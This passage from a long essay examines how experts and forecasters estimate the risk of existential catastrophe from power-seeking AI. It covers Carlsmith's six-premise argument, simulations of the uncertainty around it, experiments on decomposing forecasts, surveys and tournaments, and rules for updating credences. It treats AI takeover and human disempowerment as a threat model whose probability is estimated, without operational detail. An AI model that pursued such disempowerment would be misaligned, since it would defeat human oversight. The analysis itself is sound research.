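Bates's respondents were less extreme, but mixing their answers still had a large effect. When Bates multiplied each person's own six answers, the arithmetic mean of the results was 17.3%, compared with 9.65% in the simulation. The geometric mean of odds was 2.3% instead of 1.6%. People who gave one premise a high credence tended to do the same for others, and the random draws removed that correlation. Bates had named correlated answers as a weakness of the method, and estimated that they might have lowered the result by about half. Bates didn't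 consider this fatal when the answers differed by factors of ten or more, but the difference between 9.65% and 17.3% matters a lot to a funder choosing between them.

### The interactive model

*A model based approach to AI existential risk* provides a computer model that runs in a web browser and lets readers try different ranges. They use sliders to set a credence for each of Carlsmith's six premises, or select the credences of one of his reviewers, and then choose how wide a range to put around each. The model can also base the width on how much the reviewers disagree, by treating their answers as samples from a smooth distribution and drawing new values from it.

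With Carlsmith's credences and no ranges around them, the model gives his total of 5%. As the ranges widen, the median total falls to about 0.75%, while the mean total falls only slightly. The mean falls only because the model keeps the median of each premise's range fixed. If it kept the mean of each range fixed instead, the mean total wouldn't change.

Putting ranges on the credences leaves the mean risk unchanged but can shift the median. Someone who looked only at the median would conclude that the less she knew about AI, the safer the world was. But suppose that survival requires several things to go right, as in Soares's model, and that there are three of them, each equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance. In seven cases out of eight, the chance of survival is below 10%, so she would conclude that the risk of ruin is probably above 90%. The same ignorance can't make the world both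 safer and more dangerous, so the median alone is misleading.

The model's makers also explain why this objection doesn't undermine the result about the Fermi paradox. Sandberg and colleagues were estimating the probability that the expected number of civilisations is below one. Wider ranges put more of the totals below one, so an empty galaxy becomes more likely even if the mean stays in the millions. The chance of catastrophe, by contrast, is the mean of the totals. Catastrophe is unlikely in a simulated world with a low total, but a forecaster still has to count the worlds where it is likely.

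The model also includes the outside view separately, whereas Carlsmith had worked it into his six credences without saying how. The user rates several broad considerations, such as the poor record of earlier predictions of catastrophe and the idea that creating a more intelligent species is dangerous in itself, and then decides how much weight to give them relative to the six premises. The research fellows who discussed the model recommended equal weight. This is also a matter of judgement, but a reader who disagrees can change the weight and see how the total changes.

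### When a range helps with a decision

Bates told critics that the choice of average mattered less than the distribution, because people should act differently in low-risk and high-risk worlds. In Bates's example, a couple buy a house in an area where some houses have faulty wiring, and they put the risk of fire at 10% a year. A builder then tells them that the risk is 50% for houses wired by an electrician called Smith and 1% for all the others. The couple should now find out who wired their house instead of planning for a 10% risk. If it was Smith, they should replace the wiring or sell, and if it wasn't, they can skip the expensive insurance.

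This is a good argument for finding out which world we are in, and the range helps show how valuable that would be. Bates compared simulated worlds with a risk below 3% to those with a risk above 35%, to see which questions best separated the two groups. Among the questions about out-of-control AI, the best was whether a misbehaving system could disempower humanity. Experts and non-experts also differed most on this question, with average answers of 75.9% for the experts and 57.0% for the whole group. Bates therefore recommended more research on whether people could contain such a system.

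The house example works because the builder has explained what the two risks depend on, which the survey does not do. One respondent might answer 50% because she thinks the outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Another might answer 50% because he thinks alignment will turn out to be either very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. He could learn from research which of these is true, but she might stay at 50% whatever the research found. The simulation treats their answers as identical. If all 42 people had answered 50%, there would have been no spread, however unsure each of them was.

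A funder also needs to know whether she can change what separates high-risk worlds from low-risk ones. Suppose that alignment is nearly impossible for careless developers and easy for careful ones, and nobody knows which kind will build AGI first. A simulation would show some worlds with a very high risk and others with a very low one. Laws or agreements that kept careless developers out could move the world from the first group to the second, so this split doesn't mean that the outcome is already settled or that spending money on safety is pointless. The spread of the totals is the same whether or not anyone can make this change.

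### Adding time to the model

Widening the probability ranges doesn't change Carlsmith's list of premises. In a companion essay for the 2023 contest, Bates kept the probabilities fixed and changed the structure of the argument. Carlsmith's premises require a series of events to happen by 2070, but they don't account for what else might happen first. Out-of-control AI can no longer destroy civilisation if researchers have already found a complete solution to alignment, or if a nuclear war has already destroyed it.

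Bates modelled this as a race between an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment and an unrelated disaster. For each simulated history, Bates drew dates for these events from the same survey, and whichever came first prevented the others. The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Because the mean itself changed, the objection to the 1.6% figure doesn't apply to this result.

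The median respondent expected catastrophe in the mid-2050s and a solution to alignment in 2060, so a model that used only these two dates would always have the solution arrive a few years too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first, and when the model draws dates at random, the solution comes first in some of the simulated histories. Moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk in this model, because researchers have longer to work on alignment.

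Bates, who didn't claim to be an expert on AI, warned against trusting the exact figures. The model assumes that a solution to alignment arrives all at once and removes the whole risk. Part of the fall in the estimate to 6.7% comes from scenarios in which another disaster strikes first, so that part doesn't mean humanity is safer. When rating the difficulty of alignment or the chance of disempowerment, some respondents may have already considered that researchers could solve alignment in time. For those respondents, the model counts that possibility twice and the fall is too large.

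## Whether splitting a forecast into premises makes it more accurate

Nobody can check Carlsmith's 5% estimate until 2070, but researchers can test whether splitting improves accuracy on questions with known answers. They ask some people to answer directly and others to answer in parts, then compare the errors. Researchers have run such experiments since the 1970s, mostly with quantities, such as how much tobacco a country grows. Experiments with probabilities are rarer, and few of them involve anything like Carlsmith's chain of conditional credences.

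### Splitting quantities

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 students up to five questions each. One question asked how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half the students answered directly. The others estimated the population, the size of an average family, the share of families with cameras, the share of those with Polaroids, how much film each owner used and the share of it that was colour. The researchers then combined these figures. They measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true answer by the smaller, so if the true answer was 10, guesses of 2 and 50 would both be off by a factor of 5.

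In 13 comparisons, the split version did significantly better in nine and worse in one, where its median error was 6.0 and the direct version's was 5.9. Splitting helped most on the questions students knew least about. In one group, the median direct answer for American tobacco production was off by a factor of 103, and the median split answer by a factor of 2.1. Splitting made almost no difference for the number of families in the country, which students could already estimate well. Some of the improved answers were still too inaccurate to be useful. When students guessed how many postcards Philadelphia schoolchildren had written for a chewing-gum contest, splitting cut one group's median error from a factor of 831 to a factor of 148.

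MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that splitting helps mainly with very large, unfamiliar numbers, because people have no feel for them. They mention that the 1975 article misprinted the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and that other papers repeated the figure without questioning it. They tested ten new questions on 280 people. The errors below are geometric means.

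| Question | Correct answer | Error, direct | Error, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
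| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved the answers for five of the six large quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as about 20-fold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error from the other. Dividing one error by the other gives a median gain of about fourfold. Splitting made the answers worse for three of the four smaller quantities. For Argentine immigration, the error was almost ten times as large as when people guessed without splitting.

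The parts of the immigration question were as uncertain as the whole, and people's errors on them weren't independent. MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that a question should be split into parts that are easier to judge than the total, and whose errors don't tend in the same direction. If two estimates are each 20% too high, for example, their product is 44% too high.

If a forecaster's credences in six premises are each 20% too high, their product is about three times too high. If each credence is typically off by a factor of 1.2 but the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.6. With errors of this size, splitting the forecast makes it more accurate only if a direct estimate would typically be off by more than a factor of 1.6, or more than a factor of 3 if the errors all go the same way.

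These experiments offer only limited support for splitting Carlsmith's question. A probability of 5% isn't an extreme number. MacGregor and Armstrong thought their reasoning might also apply to tiny probabilities, such as the one in 100 million chance they give for an American dying of botulism next year, but they didn't test any. Some of Carlsmith's premises may be easier to judge than the overall probability. For example, a forecaster can use trends in computing to estimate whether APS systems will be feasible. But she has no more experience of trillion-dollar AI disasters growing into a permanent loss of human control than of existential catastrophe.

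Splitting also didn't stop people from being far too sure of their answers. Those who answered in parts expected 33% of their estimates to be within 10% of the truth, but only 9% were. For those who answered directly, the figures were 39% and 11%.

### Splitting probabilities

*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, looked for experiments on multiplying the probabilities of yes-or-no events and found the evidence weak. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that researchers had rarely compared split forecasts with those of a control group. In one exception, people forecast a series of figures better when they estimated the trend and the seasonal pattern separately, but that task has little in common with rating six premises. According to the review, splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if the extra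 questions tire people. The post suggests that four forecasters could run a small experiment of 70 forecasts in under six hours, spending 20 minutes on each.

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) comes closer to Carlsmith's procedure. Graduate business students gave probabilities for 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event. For example, someone unsure whether Sydney has more than five million people could answer once supposing that it is Australia's largest city and once supposing that it isn't. The students' probabilities were more accurate when given in parts than when given directly, and more consistent when they retook the test.

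The students' success is good evidence that people can use conditional probabilities to improve a forecast, but it doesn't show that a chain of six premises would also improve one. The usual way to combine answers like the students' is the law of total probability, which takes a weighted average. A product can be further from the truth than its worst component, as the example of six 20% errors shows, whereas an average can't be if its weights are right.

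More recent experiments use language models as forecasters and measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 variations on a basic instruction with four models and 100 questions. Telling the models to break the event into parts worsened the average score by 0.007, which chance could easily explain. Telling them to use Bayesian reasoning, which means starting with a prior probability and adjusting it for evidence, worsened the score by 0.030, which was too large a difference to attribute to chance. The models were from 2024 and received only the question and the instruction,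 so the result may not hold for stronger models with access to the news.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues got a better result with newer models and web research in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). They had AI agents write questions about late 2025, such as whether Bulgaria would receive at least eight F-16 fighters by the end of the year. For each of 500 questions, an agent also wrote three to five subquestions, which GPT-5 researched and forecast. Gemini 3 Pro was then given this material and forecast the main question. Its Brier score was 0.132, compared with 0.141 without the subquestions.

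The forecasts with subquestions were more accurate in 94.4% of random resamplings of the questions, so the gain may be real, but it is small. Gemini's probabilities came closer to how often events happened, but it became slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. It also received more research with the subquestions, some of it gathered two days later. To find out whether the subquestions themselves helped, Bosse and colleagues would need to compare these forecasts with others that had the same amount of extra research but no subquestions. Gemini also used the subforecasts as background for a direct estimate instead of multiplying them. A human forecaster could do the same by assigning probabilities to Carlsmith's premises and then estimating the overall probability directly.

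### Premise-based totals and direct estimates

Another way to test a multiplied estimate is to compare it with the estimates people give when asked directly. In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. The mean is higher than the median because some researchers gave very high answers.

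From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which encouraged 169 superforecasters and experts to change one another's minds. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the median superforecaster put the probability that AI will cause human extinction by the end of the century at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

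Kauk put the survey's question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The table compares their median answer with the other estimates.

| Who gave the estimate | Method | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Premises | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5% |
| Superforecasters in the Good Judgment study | Premises, then a stated total | The same | 2070 | 1% |
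| AI researchers in the survey | Direct | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Direct | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Direct | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Language models | Direct | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |

The AI researchers' median matches Carlsmith's 5%, but their question had no deadline and covered disempowerment by any route. Someone who shared Carlsmith's views should therefore have given it more than 5%. The superforecasters gave low figures with either method, which suggests that the choice of forecasters affects the estimate more than the use of premises does. This comparison is rough because the two groups of superforecasters rated different outcomes.

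Even a close match between comparable estimates would be weak evidence that they are accurate if the same information went into both. Carlsmith consulted surveys of AI researchers before choosing his credence in the first premise, and researchers who answered the 2023 survey may have read his report or heard its 5% estimate quoted. Two estimates by the same person, such as those in Carlsmith's long and short versions, are even less independent, so their agreement shows only that the person is consistent.

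The middle 90% of the language models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating published human estimates from their training data. If so, their agreement is better evidence of what people have written than of the risk itself.

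Asking many models doesn't help much if they share the same errors. If the errors of n forecasters have the same spread and any two have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about two. Nobody knows the actual correlation, because nobody knows the right answer, but models trained on many of the same texts could easily have one that high.

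Some of Kauk's results are harder to explain as pure repetition. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Letting models reason for longer hardly changed their best guesses but raised the upper end of their ranges. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training to see whether its answer changes.

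AI systems have become good forecasters of ordinary events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that one system now outranks superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms. This would be a good reason to trust the models' 10% only if accuracy on short-term questions carried over to questions about extinction.

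### How the tournament's short-term forecasts turned out

The tournament's organisers hoped to learn whether people who forecast the next few years well view existential risk differently from other people. By mid-2025 they knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

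| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than a simple assumption that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's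 forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

These results undermine the argument that we should accept the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk because of their record. The experts, who thought extinction more likely, did better on the AI questions. But the four AI results are weaker evidence than four unrelated mistakes would be, because a system that improves at one mathematics test will probably improve at another. Across the whole tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks.

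Carlsmith's premises help show which parts of the forecast a mistake about AI progress would affect. It would most directly affect the first premise, that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. The superforecasters in the Good Judgment study were more confident of that premise than Carlsmith was, and their total was lower because they gave the later premises lower probabilities. A mathematics score is little evidence of whether governments and companies could contain an AI system that had already caused a trillion dollars of damage.

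A newer survey also found that expecting rapid progress did not mean expecting harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, superforecasters now give a median year of 2047 and experts 2050. Yet 70% of the superforecasters thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts.

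### The case against using the numbers in policy

The tournament's results support one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Without past cases or a theory to rely on, a forecaster has only her judgement, which might still deserve trust if she had forecast similar questions accurately before. But no one has such a record, and the tournament's short-term scores couldn't substitute for one.

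Waiting won't show which forecast of human extinction was more accurate. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, and its superforecasters put it at 0.38%. If each group had given its figure for 100 unrelated events, the experts would expect three to happen and the superforecasters none or one, so the results would probably show who was closer. But extinction can happen only once, and both groups expect humanity to survive. Survival would be only 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' figure as on the experts' (99.62% divided by 97%), which is almost no evidence either way.

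Splitting the argument avoids part of this difficulty. By 2070, people will be able to check whether APS systems were feasible and whether companies had strong incentives to build them, if they first agree on what those phrases mean. But they can't check a credence conditional on an earlier premise if that premise turns out to be false. If no AI system ever causes a trillion dollars of damage, nobody will learn whether 40% was a good estimate of the chance that such damage would lead to disempowerment.

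Thorstad doubts whether a probability estimate of this kind makes methodological sense. Someone might share the doubt after seeing his own answers to Open Philanthropy, where he gave Carlsmith's third premise a probability of 0.1%. Raising it to 1% would make his total ten times as high, but it is hard to imagine evidence that would distinguish 0.1% from 1% on such a question.

One reply is that people who have to act can't avoid probabilities, because their decisions imply them. Suppose a government would pay $100 trillion to avoid a catastrophe for certain, and is considering a $1 billion safety rule that would cut the probability of the catastrophe by a tenth. The rule is worth its cost if the probability is above 0.01%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower, even if its ministers say nobody can estimate it.

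This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks that refusing to name a number is neutral. But it doesn't make the published estimates reliable, and sometimes the decision doesn't depend on which of them is right. The $1 billion rule is worth adopting whether the risk is 0.38%, 3% or 10%. If it cost $500 billion, it would be worth adopting only if the risk were above 5%, so the government would have to decide whether Carlsmith's critics or his more worried readers were right. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for policies this expensive. The assumption that the rule would reduce the risk by a tenth also needs support and may be as much of a guess as the risk estimates.

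The other reply, from Carlsmith, is that a phrase such as "significant risk" is vaguer than a number. Lifland, whose credences multiply to 30%, and a superforecaster who says 1% could both agree that the risk is significant without discovering how much they disagree. Stating numbers reveals the disagreement, though it can also suggest more precision than the forecaster intended. Carlsmith reduced that danger by also publishing a range.

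### Premises as a record of reasoning

A list of premises can be useful even if the product of their credences is a poor forecast, because it shows how the forecast was made. Lawrence and colleagues noted that many proposals for splitting forecasts rest on this audit trail, or on faith that splitting improves accuracy. The case for using the product as a forecast depends on its accuracy, and the experiments offer little direct support for multiplying a chain of conditional credences.

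Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, show how comparing premises can reveal where people disagree, even without probabilities. They used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions that guests expressed on Lex Fridman's podcast, and compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from AI. The two sides mostly disagreed about predictions and causes, and seldom about present facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagreed about how quickly AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. New evidence could help an onlooker decide between them on both questions, but it couldn't if they differed only in their values.

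Listing premises in writing also reveals assumptions that people leave unsaid in conversation. About three quarters of the conclusions Koçak and colleagues examined relied on at least one unstated premise, and roughly a third of all the causal premises were unstated.

Koçak and colleagues caution that the reasoning people give for an opinion may not be what led them to it. The same is true of credences in premises. A reviewer who was sure the risk was tiny before she opened Carlsmith's report may have looked for a premise to reject and given it 1% to defend the view she already held. If someone persuaded her to raise that credence, she might just lower another.

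## Revising the estimate over time

In May 2022, thirteen months after publishing his report, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen from about 5% to more than 10%, without giving a reason or new credences for the premises. He later explained that soon after the report came out, he had decided 5% was too low because it implied too little risk if APS systems became feasible. He had given them a 65% chance of becoming feasible by 2070. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they did, which meant being about 92% confident that humanity would avoid it. But when he imagined facing machines that outperformed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that.

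Carlsmith wasn't sure that he had seen enough new evidence in the meantime to justify doubling his estimate, and he was willing to say that his original estimate had simply been wrong. Moderate changes to his credences would have doubled it. If he had given 50% instead of 40% to both alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and 82% instead of 65% to high-impact failures, the product would have been 10.1%.

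He thinks many people make the same mistake. Suppose a man gives an 80% chance to some future AI model being alarmingly capable. In the abstract, he gives catastrophe a 20% chance if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't, so his overall figure is 18%. But if he actually met such a model, he would raise the 20% to 50%. If 50% is the right reaction, his overall figure today should be (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.1), or 42%. A bettor who knew him well could exploit the difference by getting him to promise that, if the model turns out to be alarming, he will sell her a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in a catastrophe. He would agree because he expects the ticket to be worth only $20 by then, but after seeing an alarming model he would think it was worth $50.

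Expecting to be frightened isn't always a reason to raise an estimate. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on the plane, and she should ignore this when she books her ticket. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen much more of it by then, and he would also defer to a calmer future self. This is reasonable, but his expected fear doesn't identify which premise he had underrated. Vividness can also mislead. A plausible story about Poland more than tripled the estimate of Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

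### How the total climbs as premises come true

Even if Carlsmith had kept all six credences, his total would rise whenever he learned that a premise was true. The table assumes that he learns about the premises in order, and it ignores other routes to catastrophe.

| Premises known to be true | Total | Chance of getting this far, as of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 100% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 65% |
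| 1 and 2 | 9.9% | 52% |
| 1 to 3 | 24.7% | 20.8% |
| 1 to 4 | 38% | 13.5% |
| 1 to 5 | 95% | 5.4% |

He had no reason to start with a higher figure, even though he could see that his total would probably rise, because it might also fall to zero. On his credences, there was a 52% chance that the first two premises would both turn out true, which would raise his total to 9.9%, and a 48% chance that at least one would turn out false, which would reduce it to zero. The weighted average is (0.52 × 9.9%) + (0.48 × 0%), or 5.1%, which is where he started. In every row, the total multiplied by the chance of reaching it is 5.1%.

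Someone who used Carlsmith's credences in 2021 and now reports 9.9% only because she has become certain of the first two premises hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous APS systems are. Carlsmith's own revised estimate is above 10%, so he must have raised his credence in at least one of the other four premises and therefore changed his mind about the danger.

### The 1/x limit

The rule behind this calculation is called conservation of expected evidence. It follows from the law of total probability, and it requires a person's present credence to equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. She can often predict which way her credence will move, though people sometimes think the rule forbids this. If she is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, she should be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make her more confident.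 Her expected credence is still 99%, because the likely rise is small and her credence would fall much further if the newspaper reported that the candidate had lost.

The rule does limit how far she can expect a credence to rise. Suppose her credence is c, and there is a probability p that it will at some point reach x times c. Imagine that she stops following the news at the first moment it does. Those cases contribute at least p × x × c to the average of her later credences, and the remaining cases can't contribute less than zero. Since the average has to equal c,

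p × x × c ≤ c, so p ≤ 1/x.

A forecaster should never think it more than 50% likely that her credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. By this standard, Carlsmith should have thought in 2021 that the revision he made by May 2022 was less than 50% likely.

Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, suggested an example in which a person expects to become more worried about something that probably won't happen. A woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill her, so her credence in dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will see a sign saying so after the first mile. She is 80% confident that she will see no sign, which would raise her credence in dying to 10%. After that, it will probably fall to zero, because the waterfall will probably be small.

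A forecaster should usually expect evidence to move her towards what she already believes, so someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely should expect to worry less over time. The boat passenger is an exception because she learns whether there is a waterfall before she learns how big it is. AI could be similar if people find out that APS systems are feasible well before they find out whether anyone can control them. But the passenger's estimate should rise only to 10%. If it is 50% after the first mile, either she has noticed something else, such as a loud roar, or one of her earlier figures was wrong.

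The limit is strict for very low estimates. Thorstad's credences in Carlsmith's premises multiply to 0.00002%, or one in five million, and he has since called even that too generous. Anyone with this estimate should think there is at most a one in 10,000 chance that it will ever rise to 0.2%, and at most a one in 50,000 chance that it will rise to 1%. Thorstad gave APS systems a 75% chance of becoming feasible, so learning that they were feasible should raise his total by only a third. If an impressive new model raised his estimate to 1%, he would have to conclude that he had badly misjudged something.

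Carlsmith also considers people who won't take the risk seriously until it has conventional academic support. Suppose someone would raise her estimate of the risk to 1% if a leading scientific journal published a good paper defending the argument, and she thinks there is a 10% chance of this within ten years. Her estimate should already be at least 0.1%.

The same reasoning applies to people who are almost certain of catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99% gives survival a 0.01% chance, so she should be at least 99% sure that she will never raise her estimate of survival to 1%. Soares put the total above 77%, which leaves less than 23% for survival. He should therefore think there is less than a 46% chance that he will ever consider humanity as likely to survive as not.

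Large falls in a low estimate are much easier to reconcile with the rule. *My AI vibes are shifting* lowered its estimate from 5% to 1%, so the probability of avoiding catastrophe rose only from 95% to 99%. A consistent forecaster at 5% could have been up to 96% confident that the estimate would later fall to 1%. One reader complained that the post listed many changed risks without making clear why together they justified such a fall. If the post had given a credence for each premise before and after the change, readers could have seen which premises accounted for the fall.

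Frequent swings are harder to defend. Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood. A consistent forecaster at 1% has at most a 10% chance of reaching 10%, and at most a 91% chance of returning to 1% from there, so the chance of the round trip is at most about 9%. The chance of making it twice is below 1%. Someone whose estimate makes the round trip every month isn't responding properly to evidence. Grace explains the swings by saying that people can keep only some of the considerations in mind at once, and different ones come to mind on different days. In that case, a sensible estimate would average over the moods. A forecaster who spent half her time at 1% and half at 10% would settle on 5.5%, which is close to the figure Carlsmith published.

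Breaking the limit shows that someone has made a mistake, but the mistake could be in either the old figure or the new one. Carlsmith warns against keeping an estimate low just to stay consistent with an earlier one. Most published estimates are quick guesses, made without working out what the estimator expected to believe later. For example, a woman who says there is a one in 10⁵⁰ chance that the next president will be a potato, and a second later changes this to one in 10⁴⁰, has raised her estimate ten-billion-fold without receiving strong new evidence.

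### Gradual trends and fixed deadlines

Some people have become slightly more worried about AI every year. Critics tell them to "just update all the way". *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* replies that a steady rise can be rational. Suppose a woman thinks that AI will destroy humanity in ten years unless someone solves alignment first. She gives a solution a 50% chance, spread evenly over the ten years. After one year without a solution, her credence in catastrophe should rise from 50% to 52.6%. It should reach 66.7% after five years and 90.9% after nine. If she extrapolated the trend and went straight to 100%, she would ignore the chance that someone will solve alignment next year, which would bring the risk to zero.

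A sudden jump is right in other cases. If her only reason for a low estimate was a particular obstacle to dangerous AI, and engineers overcome it, she should raise her estimate sharply at once. One commenter added that after a series of increases, the right response may even be to lower the estimate. Suppose several acquaintances tell her, one after another, that they have started to worry, all because of the same technical result. If she raises her estimate each time, she counts that result repeatedly, and her estimate may already be too high.

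A fixed deadline produces a trend in the other direction. Another commenter recalled a prediction market on whether someone would assassinate Vladimir Putin by a certain date, in which the probability fell steadily as the date approached. Carlsmith's premises have a deadline of 2070, and he gave 65% to the first, that APS systems would be feasible by then. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 spread that probability evenly over the next fifty years. If APS systems still weren't feasible in 2045, her credence that they would be by 2070 should be 0.325 / (0.325 + 0.35), or 48%. If she kept Carlsmith's other credences, her total would fall from 5.1% to 3.8%. It should probably fall further, because a trillion-dollar disaster and a takeover would also have to happen in the remaining years.

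An estimate of the risk by 2070 can fall because less time is left, even if AI has not become safer. A forecaster who wants to know whether the danger is growing should keep the length of the period the same, for example by asking each year about the next fifty years. If APS systems arrived early, the estimate would rise. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is an average over worlds in which they arrive at different times, such as 2030 or 2069. Arrival in 2030 would leave forty years in which things could go wrong, so a forecaster who learns of it may need to raise the credences in the later premises as well as the first.

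### Other people's estimates as evidence

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report put the total risk at 1%, which lowered his estimate only slightly. Their written arguments had mostly failed to persuade him, and he was unsure how much to trust their bare numbers on questions about the distant future. He had also already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does. But he accepted that he had to lower his estimate somewhat, because he would have raised it if their figures had been higher than his.

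For example, suppose a forecaster estimates the risk at 10% and is 70% confident that a panel will give a lower figure than hers. If a higher figure would raise her estimate to 17%, then to be consistent, a lower one must reduce it to 7%, because (0.3 × 17%) + (0.7 × 7%) = 10%. If she had been 90% confident of a lower figure, it would need to reduce her estimate only to 9.2%, because a result she expected more strongly should change her estimate less.

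When revising an estimate in light of other people's, it also matters how they reached theirs. According to Carlsmith, superforecasters generally give lower figures than his even after engaging with the arguments, and he treated this as a real data point. A participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament replied that at least one of its groups had barely argued at all, and that most of the superforecasters hadn't engaged in any depth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the tournament's superforecasters have not been more accurate than its experts so far.

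How much an estimator defers to others can change an estimate more than a year of news does. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) revises an estimate built from eleven claims, at least one of which has to be true if AI won't cause a catastrophe. Reassessing the claims raised Robins's figure from 37.5% to 42.2%. He then gave this figure 40% of the weight and the superforecasters' 0.88% the other 60%, which produced 17.42%. A year earlier, his final estimate was 3.38% because he had also lowered his figure to account for the failure of past predictions that the world would end and the apparent calm of AI developers and officials.

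He now considers those two adjustments mistakes. Most prophets of doom had no expertise in what they were warning about, so he prefers to compare AI with other cases in which leading experts said their own field might destroy humanity. The only one he can find is nuclear weapons. Applying his new method to the old 37.5% gives 15.5%. Of the 14-point rise in his estimate, about 12 points therefore come from the change of method and only about 2 from his new credences in the claims.

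Robins admits that his 60% weight is largely arbitrary and that he could have combined the figures on a logarithmic scale. Taking the geometric mean of the odds with the same weights gives 4.9% instead of 17.42%. The superforecasters' figure was for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which isn't quite the outcome he was estimating. He is right that there is no rule for how much to defer to others, so it helps that he published his own figure separately from the combined one.

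### The search for evidence that would change minds

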